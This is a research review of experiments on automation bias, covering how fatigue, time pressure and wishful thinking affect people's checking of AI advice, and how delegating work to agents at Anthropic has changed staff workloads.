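In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each, using real GPT-4 output, including its mistakes. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning did so about 30% of the time, and those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities did so 63% to 80% of the time. Some of these radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided, so the percentages overstate the effect of the advice.

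The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above a group without AI. This is weak evidence that reading an agent's reasoning protects researchers from its errors, because GPT-4 was itself right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where its output was equally right or wrong in every format, the explanations made no significant difference.

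In other experiments, people rarely gave up a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In 29 others, correct advice led them to correct a mistake. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher than 7% among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

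### Tests outside medicine

Doctors may be a better model for researchers than online volunteers, because they have a professional duty to be careful, but online experiments can be much larger. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five online experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could decline to answer any of them. The AI model almost always got these questions wrong.

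In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could ask it for advice declined 6% of the time. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Access to AI also made people more confident and less accurate. Among participants in the third experiment who were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

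For AI research, the drop in "I don't know" answers may be more worrying than the wrong answers. Experiments often have no clear result, and a researcher who would have called one inconclusive may accept an agent's confident summary. But she can usually check the summary against the data, whereas a participant who had forgotten a film had nothing to check the advice against.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its errors. This may be relevant to AI labs, which hire people who believe in the technology, although someone can believe that AI will become powerful without trusting today's agent to read a file correctly.

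*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary office work. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of tasks. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own skills reported more. Respondents also said their work was shifting from doing tasks to overseeing them.

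Unlike the experiments, this survey relied entirely on self-reports, with no inserted errors or observation of people checking. People who check badly may not know it. Confidence in AI also may not cause people to think less about its output. Someone using AI to reword a routine email has good reason both to trust it and to think little about the result.

### Evidence that people resist AI advice

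*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Participants did an identification task and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Automation bias, a switch to the AI's wrong answer, occurred in 3.9% of the cadets' responses and 9.0% of the public's.

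Experts doing their own kind of work may also be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that these workers had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

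Results from working clinics are also mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so there was no sign that they had copied its conclusions. They may have checked its assessments carefully or ignored them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya lost confidence in an AI tool after it gave some poor recommendations, and then ignored many good ones.

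AI researchers should be closer to the careful end of this range because they are experts, have a strong interest in the answer, and know how agents fail. But the radiologists who lost nearly half of their accuracy were also experts, doing something close to their daily work.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

Checking takes time, and someone who relies on a system that is usually right may be using it well. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid made errors that students without it avoided, but they got five more events right overall. Based on her averages, if they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped being useful on balance once it failed on about one event in five, rather than the actual 12 in 100. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which would be wrong if missing one gauge could crash the aircraft.

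The same reasoning applies to an agent's reports. Suppose that a check takes 30 minutes and always finds an error if there is one, and that an undetected error wastes 10 hours of later work. If the agent is wrong in one report out of 50, checking saves an average of 12 minutes of later work per report, which is less time than the check takes. If it is wrong in one out of 15, checking saves an average of 40 minutes, which is more. Whether a researcher who skips the check is being sensible or complacent therefore depends on the agent's error rate.

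A missed error doesn't prove complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that even a person who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. For example, if an AI agent mislabels four of the 400 items in a dataset, a researcher who inspects 20 at random has only about a 19% chance of seeing any of the errors. If she misses them, she may still have checked as many labels as the agent's track record justified.

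To answer this objection, experimenters need to decide in advance how much checking is enough, then record how much people do. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, where 24 participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would need to see to confirm each diagnosis, and the computer recorded which ones each participant opened. They measured complacency as the difference between the readings needed and the readings opened.

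Participants opened too few readings to verify the aid's advice. Those who then made a commission error by following a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least, but others who also checked too little avoided the error. Complacency therefore made commission errors more likely but not inevitable.

Even this standard is demanding, because it assumes that every diagnosis deserves a full check. A lab could build a fairer standard for its own work by listing the files needed to confirm each kind of result and measuring how often its agents get that kind of result wrong. It could then compare the checking that the error rate justifies with the files that researchers open. Records of which files researchers open probably exist already, but the error rates would take a lot of work to measure.

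Marcoccia and colleagues tried to avoid the objection differently, by using an AI model that was nearly always wrong. They argue that relying on it could not be sensible delegation. But the participants did not know how bad it was, and most people's experience of AI models would have led them to expect better, so asking for its advice could have been reasonable. Their confidence is harder to defend, since they had no way of telling whether the answer was right.

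### What makes people check more?

Giving orders has been among the least successful ways experimenters have tried to make people more careful. In a second experiment with the simulated flight, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction. Neither the order nor the prompt significantly reduced errors.

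A short explanation of automation bias worked better. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, about a third fewer than the 3.84 obeyed by those with ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to question when an instruction is missing. A lab could easily give its staff such a briefing, but it would probably help more with an agent's bad recommendations than with problems the agent never mentions.

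In the same experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the students working alone. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so this is a fair test of a busy colleague who glances at the same screen. It provides little evidence about a colleague who reruns the analysis independently, which is what a lab would want from a second reviewer.

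Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

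Financial incentives had a modest effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In one, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. They asked for AI advice on an average of 4.53 of six questions, compared with 5.27 among those without the incentive. They answered 16% of questions correctly, compared with 11%, and said "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 2%. But people without AI who had the same incentive declined to answer 41% of the time.

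Researchers are more like the pilots than the students because their names are already on their results, so telling them that accuracy matters would probably add little. A lab might achieve more by rerunning a random sample of approved results and telling the people who approved them what it found, because they otherwise never learn about many of the errors they miss. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI researchers.

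Bahner and colleagues let some participants see an automated aid make wrong diagnoses during training, and only told others that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked significantly more readings afterwards. This should transfer fairly well to AI research, where a new employee could practise on old agent reports with known errors.

Planting errors in real work is riskier. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The Kenyan clinicians' loss of confidence suggests she was right to worry. A planted error could also end up in someone's paper if nobody removed it.

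In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about four fifths when it varied, which makes varying reliability look like one of the strongest remedies for complacency. No lab would make its agents worse at random, but it may not need to, because agents already succeed at some tasks and fail at others that look no harder. This unevenness should keep researchers more alert than pilots with a dependable autopilot, though steady improvement in agents could remove that benefit.

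A more practical version is to give the task back to the person occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, returned the engine-monitoring task to volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of a session. After the automation resumed, these volunteers caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never had the task back. Bainbridge had similarly suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Some engineers at Anthropic already solve a problem without Claude from time to time, but they do it to keep their skills, and nobody has measured whether it improves their checking.

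Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a person think before relying on AI, and notes that such steps reduce over-reliance. The main evidence is an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*. It compared designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away with forcing designs, which made people answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, but people liked the most effective ones least.

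The medical experts and West Point cadets also answered before seeing the advice, and they rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one. This fits the theory, but neither comparison included people who saw the advice immediately, so the low switching rates may have other causes.

Forming an answer before seeing the system's takes a doctor a few minutes, but it could require an AI researcher to do the whole project, which would defeat the purpose of delegating it. The researcher can still write down, before opening the agent's report, roughly what result she expects and which finding would make her suspicious. If she expects a new training method to improve a score by two points and the agent reports nineteen, she has a reason to inspect the data. But if the agent wrongly reports two points, the error will seem to confirm her prediction, so she also needs to choose at least one check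 that she will do whatever the report says.

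## Do fatigue, time pressure or wishful thinking weaken checking?

Most of the automation-bias experiments used rested volunteers who didn't care what the answer was, so they can't show whether tired, hurried or hopeful people check less. Other experiments have varied these conditions, and the evidence is strongest for time pressure. People accepted clearly more of an AI's wrong answers when their time was limited. Wishful thinking affects how people judge evidence in general, but apparently nobody has tested whether it affects how they check an AI agent's research. The evidence on fatigue is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite effect. In the most relevant experiment, people checked more carefully after a night awake than they did during the day.

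### A night without sleep

People may check less when they are tired. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review written for clinicians, lists the end of a shift among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors.

Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey tested the effect of tiredness in an experiment published in 2011. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide. When a part such as a valve broke, an automated aid diagnosed the cause. For half of the students, the aid also made the repair once they approved it. Students could check a diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow readings and graphs. As in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the researchers recorded how many of the necessary readings each student opened.

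Every student did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first. The researchers warned the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check it. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in each student's second session, when it made one mistake. The mistake came during the day for sixteen students and at night for sixteen.

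| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Slow reactions can't explain much of the extra three seconds, since the students' reaction times on a separate test were only 16 milliseconds longer at night. They also opened more readings at night, as a careful person would. Among the students who saw the mistake during the day, the nine who caught it had opened every reading they needed for that fault, while the seven who missed it had opened an average of 61.5% of them.

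The students took extra care at night, but they also rated the work as more effortful and became slower at a second task as the session went on. That task was to click an icon about twice a minute to confirm a communication link. Students whose aid had been doing the repairs had particular trouble at night when the researchers switched it off and they had to diagnose faults by hand again.

The tired students seem to have prioritized their main task and neglected a minor one. That is reassuring for AI labs only if researchers treat reviewing agents' work as part of their main task.

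There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. Only eight students made the critical error, so a few different decisions would have changed the result. All of them knew they had been up all night for an experiment, which gave them a reason to be on guard. The researchers also suggest that students may have checked readings partly to stay awake, and that this might happen only when people have little else to do. They had expected the opposite, because Robert Hockey and colleagues found in 1998 that people who lost a night's sleep sampled less information while supervising a similar system.

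A later experiment did not find that fatigue changed how much people relied on bad advice. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 military personnel trained to search sonar scans of the sea floor for threats awake for more than 24 hours. Software marked possible threats on the scans, sometimes wrongly. The participants accepted 27% of the wrong marks when they were alert, then 21% and 23% in two later sessions when they were tired. They found about 80% of the main targets throughout.

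The participants' judgement of their own work did get worse. By the last session they were more confident in their false alarms than at the start. They trusted the software less but kept using it in much the same way. For a lab, unwarranted confidence could matter as much as a skipped check, because a researcher who feels sure of a result is less likely to ask a colleague to check it.

The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of fatigue. Smith and colleagues think that expertise and practice, more than the software, kept performance steady. Every tired session used the software, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

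More checking doesn't guarantee better judgement either. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment suggesting that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. Reichenbach's students had learned which readings to expect for each fault, but a researcher with a strange training log may first have to realise that one of her own assumptions is wrong. If she is short of sleep, she might open every file and still miss the wrong assumption.

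### Long shifts and burnout

The assumption that fatigue weakens checking fits studies of ordinary shifts better than it fits the all-night experiments. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue in the perception of task* cites a study of 4,000 health care workers who washed their hands 8% less often over a shift. Handwashing, like reading an agent's log, takes time, and nobody is likely to notice if a person skips it once. The same article cites a study of 204 primary care doctors who prescribed more antibiotics of doubtful value as three-hour sessions went on.

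These studies observed people at work without experimentally varying how tired they were, so factors other than fatigue may explain part of the results. Staff may also be busier late in a shift, or see different patients. In the article's best-known example, parole judges granted 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, but critics have argued that the order of prisoners' cases explains part of the drop.

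People may compensate only for fatigue they notice, which could explain the difference between shifts and all-nighters. A student still awake at 5 a.m. knows she is exhausted, while a nurse in the eleventh hour of a shift may feel much as she did in the tenth. In Wiehler and colleagues' experiment, a day of hard mental work changed people's choices, but they reported no more fatigue than people who had done easy work. If the same is true of checking, an ordinary twelve-hour day could be riskier than a night without sleep. This is conjecture, and testing it would require an experiment with a decision aid over a whole working day.

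Burnout is harder to study in a laboratory than sleep loss. Sleep-loss experiments last a night or two, but burnout lasts for months, and experimenters could not ethically subject people to it for that long. Medicine has the most evidence on burnout and professional errors. In 2018, Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 47 studies of more than 42,000 doctors and found that burnout was associated with about twice the odds of involvement in a patient safety incident.

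The association between burnout and medical errors doesn't establish that burnout causes errors. Colin West and colleagues followed trainee doctors at the Mayo Clinic and reported in 2006 that burnt-out trainees were more likely to report a major error later, and that trainees who reported an error became more burnt out afterwards. Making a serious mistake is distressing, so burnout and errors probably each make the other more likely.

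Self-reports are also a problem, because burnout includes a reduced sense of accomplishment, which may lead people to judge their own work harshly. In a 2008 study of 123 trainee paediatricians in three hospitals, Amy Fahrenkopf and colleagues avoided this by looking for medication errors without relying on the trainees to report them. Burnt-out trainees made errors at about the same rate as the others. Trainees with depression made about six times as many errors as those without it, so researchers who measure only burnout could attribute some of depression's effect to burnout.

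Errors in treating patients are also a broader category than failures to check automated advice, and burnout could affect the two differently. In a better test, a lab would reduce the workload of randomly chosen teams for six months, then measure their burnout and how many planted errors they caught.

### Working against the clock

Deadlines are much easier to create in an experiment. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to act as doctors for sick aliens. Participants had to choose a medicine for each alien based on its symptoms and its own treatment rules. Some had no help, while others saw an AI's recommendation and a short explanation, either before answering or after giving a first answer.

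In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw countdown timers for the session and for each puzzle, and the others saw none. The table compares people who had no help with those who saw the recommendation before answering.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle, with AI | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Over-reliance on wrong recommendations | 41% | 59% |
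| Correct answers, with AI | 77% | 74% |
| Correct answers, without AI | 66% | 51% |

People under time pressure relied much more on the AI's wrong recommendations, a statistically significant difference. But their overall accuracy fell by only three percentage points, compared with fifteen for people without AI, because the AI was right often enough to make up for most of the harm. Relying on it was therefore a sensible way to save time on average, even though more of its mistakes got through. A lab that tracked only the overall success of its projects could miss a similar rise in uncaught AI mistakes.

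Under time pressure, giving a first answer before seeing the AI's still offered some protection against over-reliance, which was 44% among people who did this and 59% among those who saw the AI's recommendation first. It also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, so a hurried team would be tempted to skip it.

The smaller experiment's results are less clear, probably because its timers had a lasting effect. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had already worked under time pressure stayed fast after the timers disappeared, so many of their blocks without timers were still hurried. The effect lasted for minutes, and nobody knows whether researchers who have just finished a three-week sprint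 keep skimming reports in the fourth week.

Other experiments mostly support the idea that hurry weakens checking. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure relied more on AI advice, distinguished less well between good and bad advice, and gave fewer correct answers. People who stood to lose money took 40% longer than the comparison group over their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they didn't use the advice any better. A researcher before a release usually has both a deadline and a lot to lose, and this experiment gives little reason to think that high stakes would cancel out the effect of the deadline.

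Medical experts showed a smaller change in the same direction. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), they did the same kind of tumour-cell task as in *Stuck on Suggestions*, making 280 assessments under time pressure and 280 without it. Their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate completely. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the AI's estimates were right, so the increase alone doesn't show that the experts made worse decisions.

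Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure sometimes made people rely on AI less, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Anchoring may explain this. People tend to start from the first answer they have and adjust it as they think, and they stop adjusting sooner when time is short. If the first answer is the AI's, they end up closer to it. Cao's participants gave their own answers before they saw the AI's recommendation, so time pressure could have made them stick to those answers.

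If that explanation is right, delegating a whole project puts a researcher in the riskier position. She has no answer of her own to start from, so the agent's conclusion becomes the anchor. When a deadline cuts her review short, she will probably settle on an answer close to the agent's.

### Busy people and difficult checks

Competing tasks can leave a person short of attention even without a deadline. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes complacency to such tasks. If these were the whole explanation, a lab could protect its checks from complacency by giving reviewers nothing else to do.

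Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, questioned this view. They searched 890 papers and found 40 eligible studies, six of them in health care. For each task, they rated how complex verifying the automation's output was. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically when verification was complex and people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a display.

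People can check a simple gauge at a glance, so they usually manage it unless something distracts them. To verify a diagnosis, they have to collect several facts, remember them and work out whether they fit together, which can be too much even without distractions. Multitasking may be only one of the things that make verification too demanding. Difficult material would be another, and a researcher reviewing an unfamiliar experiment would face it even with no other work to do.

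The review compares studies that differed in many ways besides verification complexity. Lyell and Coiera also note that few of the studies tested whether people with automation made significantly more errors than people without it. Their conclusion is therefore more a reasonable hypothesis than an established result.

The same pair then helped to test it, and the results differed from what the review would suggest. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list had three drugs in simple cases and eight in complex ones, including one that would be unsafe. In some simple cases, the researchers interrupted students as they read about a drug and made them calculate a dose before going on.

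The prescribing software sometimes warned about the unsafe drug and was sometimes switched off. In other cases it was faulty, so it failed to warn about the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one instead.

| Students who missed the unsafe drug | Software off | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case | 46% | 79% |
| Simple case with an interruption | 55% | 79% |
| Complex case | 48% | 75% |

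Faulty software made students miss far more unsafe drugs, but interruptions and complexity made no significant difference. With faulty software, nearly four fifths of the students missed the unsafe drug even in the simplest cases, so they had little room to do worse.

Records of what the students read show that the workload did change how they checked. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), those who opened the drug reference spent 34% of their time on it in simple cases and about 20% in complex ones. Given the typical length of each kind of case, that is roughly 18 seconds of reading per drug with three drugs and 8 seconds with eight. The software also reduced the time students spent on the reference, from 34% when the software was off to 27% when it was faulty and 18% when it was correct.

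Opening the page that contradicted a false alarm helped, but 46% of the students who opened it still obeyed the alarm. This resembles the earlier finding that people can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in.

A separate analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed unsafe drugs had experienced less mental load than those who caught them. This does not fit well with the idea that overload causes poor checking. The students who missed them probably experienced less load because checking is hard work and they skipped it. If a lab surveyed its staff about how demanding their reviews were, the least careful reviewers might therefore give the lowest ratings.

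Time may explain why the alien puzzles and the prescribing cases gave different results. The students had nearly three times as many drugs to prescribe in complex cases, but they could spend longer on them. A typical complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simpler one. The people treating aliens couldn't take extra time when the timers were running. A heavy workload may be most harmful when the deadline is fixed, as it often is before a model release.

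### Wanting a result to be true

Time pressure may stop researchers from checking when they want to, and wishful thinking may leave them feeling no need to check even when they have time. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave the standard account of how such hopes affect thinking. She distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with accuracy goals put in more effort and consider relevant information more carefully, while those with directional goals choose the beliefs and methods most likely to give them the answer they want.

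Kunda argued that people can believe what they want only if they can find a justification that would seem reasonable to an impartial observer. A researcher can't convince herself that a model works if it crashes every time she runs it. But research produces many ambiguous results, and these leave her much more freedom to believe what she wants.

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez published an experiment in which people applied different standards to good and bad news about their own health. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the procedure. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green, believing this was a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary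 paper that never changed colour.

People who hoped the strip would turn green waited longer before accepting that it hadn't, and they were more likely to repeat the test. Everyone saw the same kind of strip, so the difference came from what the result would mean for them.

Checking bad news more carefully can be rational, though. Most of these participants presumably felt healthy, so a sign of illness would have been surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to double-check a surprising result. Similarly, if nine earlier runs showed that a training method helps, a researcher has good reason to suspect an error when the tenth shows harm. An experiment on whether hope affects a researcher's checking would have to vary how much she wants a result without changing how much she expects it.

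Applying this research to AI labs is inference. For example, suppose a researcher needs to show by Friday that a new training method makes a model invent fewer citations. On Thursday, an agent reports that the rate has fallen from 12% to 9%.

1. She reads the summary and sees the result she hoped for. It also seems plausible, because the method was meant to do this.
2. She opens three transcripts that the agent chose as examples, and in all of them the new model behaves well.
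3. She approves the result. She hasn't checked whether both models answered the same questions, or whether the fall is larger than the usual variation between runs.

If the agent had reported a rise from 12% to 15%, she would probably have made both checks. She might have found that the new model got harder questions, and she would have been right to ask for another run. But if she looks for errors only in disappointing results, she will correct only the errors that make the method look bad.

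Selective reruns can mislead a researcher even if she runs each experiment correctly. Suppose a method does nothing, but random variation makes it look helpful in 20% of runs. If she accepts the first result, she has a 20% chance of a false success. If she reruns a disappointing result up to three times and stops at the first good one, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

Agents could make wishful thinking a bigger problem by making experiments easier to rerun. A researcher had a reason to accept a disappointing result when another run meant two more days of her own work, but now she can request one in a single sentence. The simplest protection is to decide the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

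A well-rested researcher could go through the same three steps, and being alert might even help her find a convincing reason to rerun a disappointing test. A tired colleague from another team may read more slowly, but she gains nothing by stopping at a convenient point, so a lab might do better to have her check an important result instead of the rested researcher.

### An experiment to separate the causes

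A lab could find out which of these factors affects its own checks by asking researchers to review agents' reports that contain planted errors. Half the errors would make a result look better than it is, and half would make it look worse. If fatigue is the problem, researchers should miss more errors of both kinds when tired than when rested. If time pressure is the problem, they should miss fewer of both kinds when given an extra hour. If wishful thinking is the problem, they should mainly miss errors that favour the result they want, and an extra hour would help little if they have already decided to stop looking.

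To vary how much people want the result, the lab could give each report both to researchers whose project depends on it and to researchers from unrelated teams. It would need to count favourable and unfavourable errors separately. Suppose the unrelated researchers miss 35% of each kind, while those with a stake miss 50% of the favourable errors and 20% of the unfavourable ones. Both groups miss 35% overall, so a lab that looked only at the total would conclude that having a stake makes no difference.

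## Does delegating research lighten the workload?

Delegating a task to an agent usually saves time, but people often spend that time on more tasks, and some say supervising agents wears them out. Most of the evidence comes from office workers and software engineers. The evidence closest to AI research is Anthropic's October 2026 study of its employees, including researchers.

Even the time saved on a single task can be smaller than it looks. Anthropic had Claude estimate how much time it saved people in 100,000 conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken an average of 1.4 hours without AI and took 80% less time with it, but this leaves out any time people spent checking the result after the conversation. An 80% saving would cut an 84-minute task to about 17 minutes. If checking took another 30 minutes, the person would save 37 minutes, or 44%.

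### Six agent hours for every employee hour

For the October study, Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' notes on job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (roughly, "Employment changes inside Anthropic"), points out that outsiders can't reproduce the results because the company published only aggregate figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, and the newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. A possible listing is a good reason to be wary of the productivity figures, but less of a reason to doubt the complaints about agents, since these are unlikely to help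 sell shares.

By August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the figure was 19 hours, according to 박. Most English-language accounts give only the company-wide figure, but 19 is plausible because engineers and researchers get far more output from agents than other staff do.

Both ratios depend heavily on how Wilmers and colleagues counted hours. They added up the hours of subagents (agents started by another agent). If a researcher opens one session and ten subagents each run for an hour, that counts as at least ten agent hours, although she has only one conversation to follow. For employees, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. If researchers work 80 hours, as some lab staff have reported, the ratio in the research organisation falls from 19 to 9.5. Because the calculation assumes everyone works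 40 hours, it can't show whether delegation has shortened anyone's week.

### Waiting agents and unread output

Agents in these sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. An agent waits when its user is at lunch as well as when its user is busy, and a waiting agent doesn't tire anyone by itself, so this figure doesn't show that users were overloaded. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the paper doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

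The interviews are better evidence of strain. One engineer complained that agents ask for help as urgently with trivial problems as with serious ones. Someone running six agents therefore has to interrupt her own work to find out which request matters.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted the output to words at 0.75 words per token and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department.

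| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. A week has only 168 hours, and a researcher who read for half of a 40-hour week would get through less than 5% of the material, so she has to decide what to skip. She doesn't need to read it all, since much of it is probably code and working notes, but reading code carefully is slower than the assumed speed.

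Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which means writing standing instructions for agents, building dashboards to watch them, and setting one agent to review another. Its share of interactive Claude sessions rose from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report on the study. In the infrastructure department it reached 29%. The 22% comes from an automatic classifier that read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so it doesn't measure the share of employees' time, although Bot Mutiny describes it that way. The share of time could be much higher or lower.

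Meta-work can lighten the load or add to it. An instruction that stops an agent from asking the same question twenty times saves attention, but a new dashboard may be another screen to watch. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, 20% of the answers to an open question about daily work described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes". The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company tripled in size that year, which explains some of the increase, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

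### Where the saved time went

Anthropic's engineers have used agents to produce more. In the company's August 2025 staff survey, people already reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but getting considerably more done. The later study found that commits (saved code changes) per engineer had grown to 5.1 times their December 2025 level.

Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not, to separate the effect of agents from the company's growth. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Engineers' code output rose quickly after adoption. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and someone might start using agents because she has just taken on a big project, which would have raised her output anyway.

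The interviews suggest that people seldom used the time they saved to rest. One employee used it to hold 30% more customer meetings. Staff move on to harder problems when a new model arrives, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. That comment is one of the few from inside a lab that directly connect pressure to delegation.

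A randomised trial avoids the problem of people choosing when to adopt. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. None had used coding agents regularly before. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* that their work also scored no better on quality.

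Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. Until then, these researchers probably have more unfinished work to keep track of. They also used AI for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds up under reasonable changes to the analysis. In the group with free access, 39% did so, compared with 28% of the control group.

### What deleted code can show

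Wilmers and colleagues found no sign of the widespread failures in new code that one might expect if engineers were producing five times as many commits and checking them badly. They compared code written by an agent with code the same person had written by hand in the same month and directory. People deleted similar proportions of both within 90 days, and they reverted (explicitly undid) changes of both kinds at similar rates.

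Comparing each engineer with herself was sensible, because careful and careless engineers may use agents to different degrees. If many changes had soon broken something or been thrown out by colleagues, the results would probably have shown it. This is evidence against the idea that engineers are filling the codebase with bad code they haven't read.

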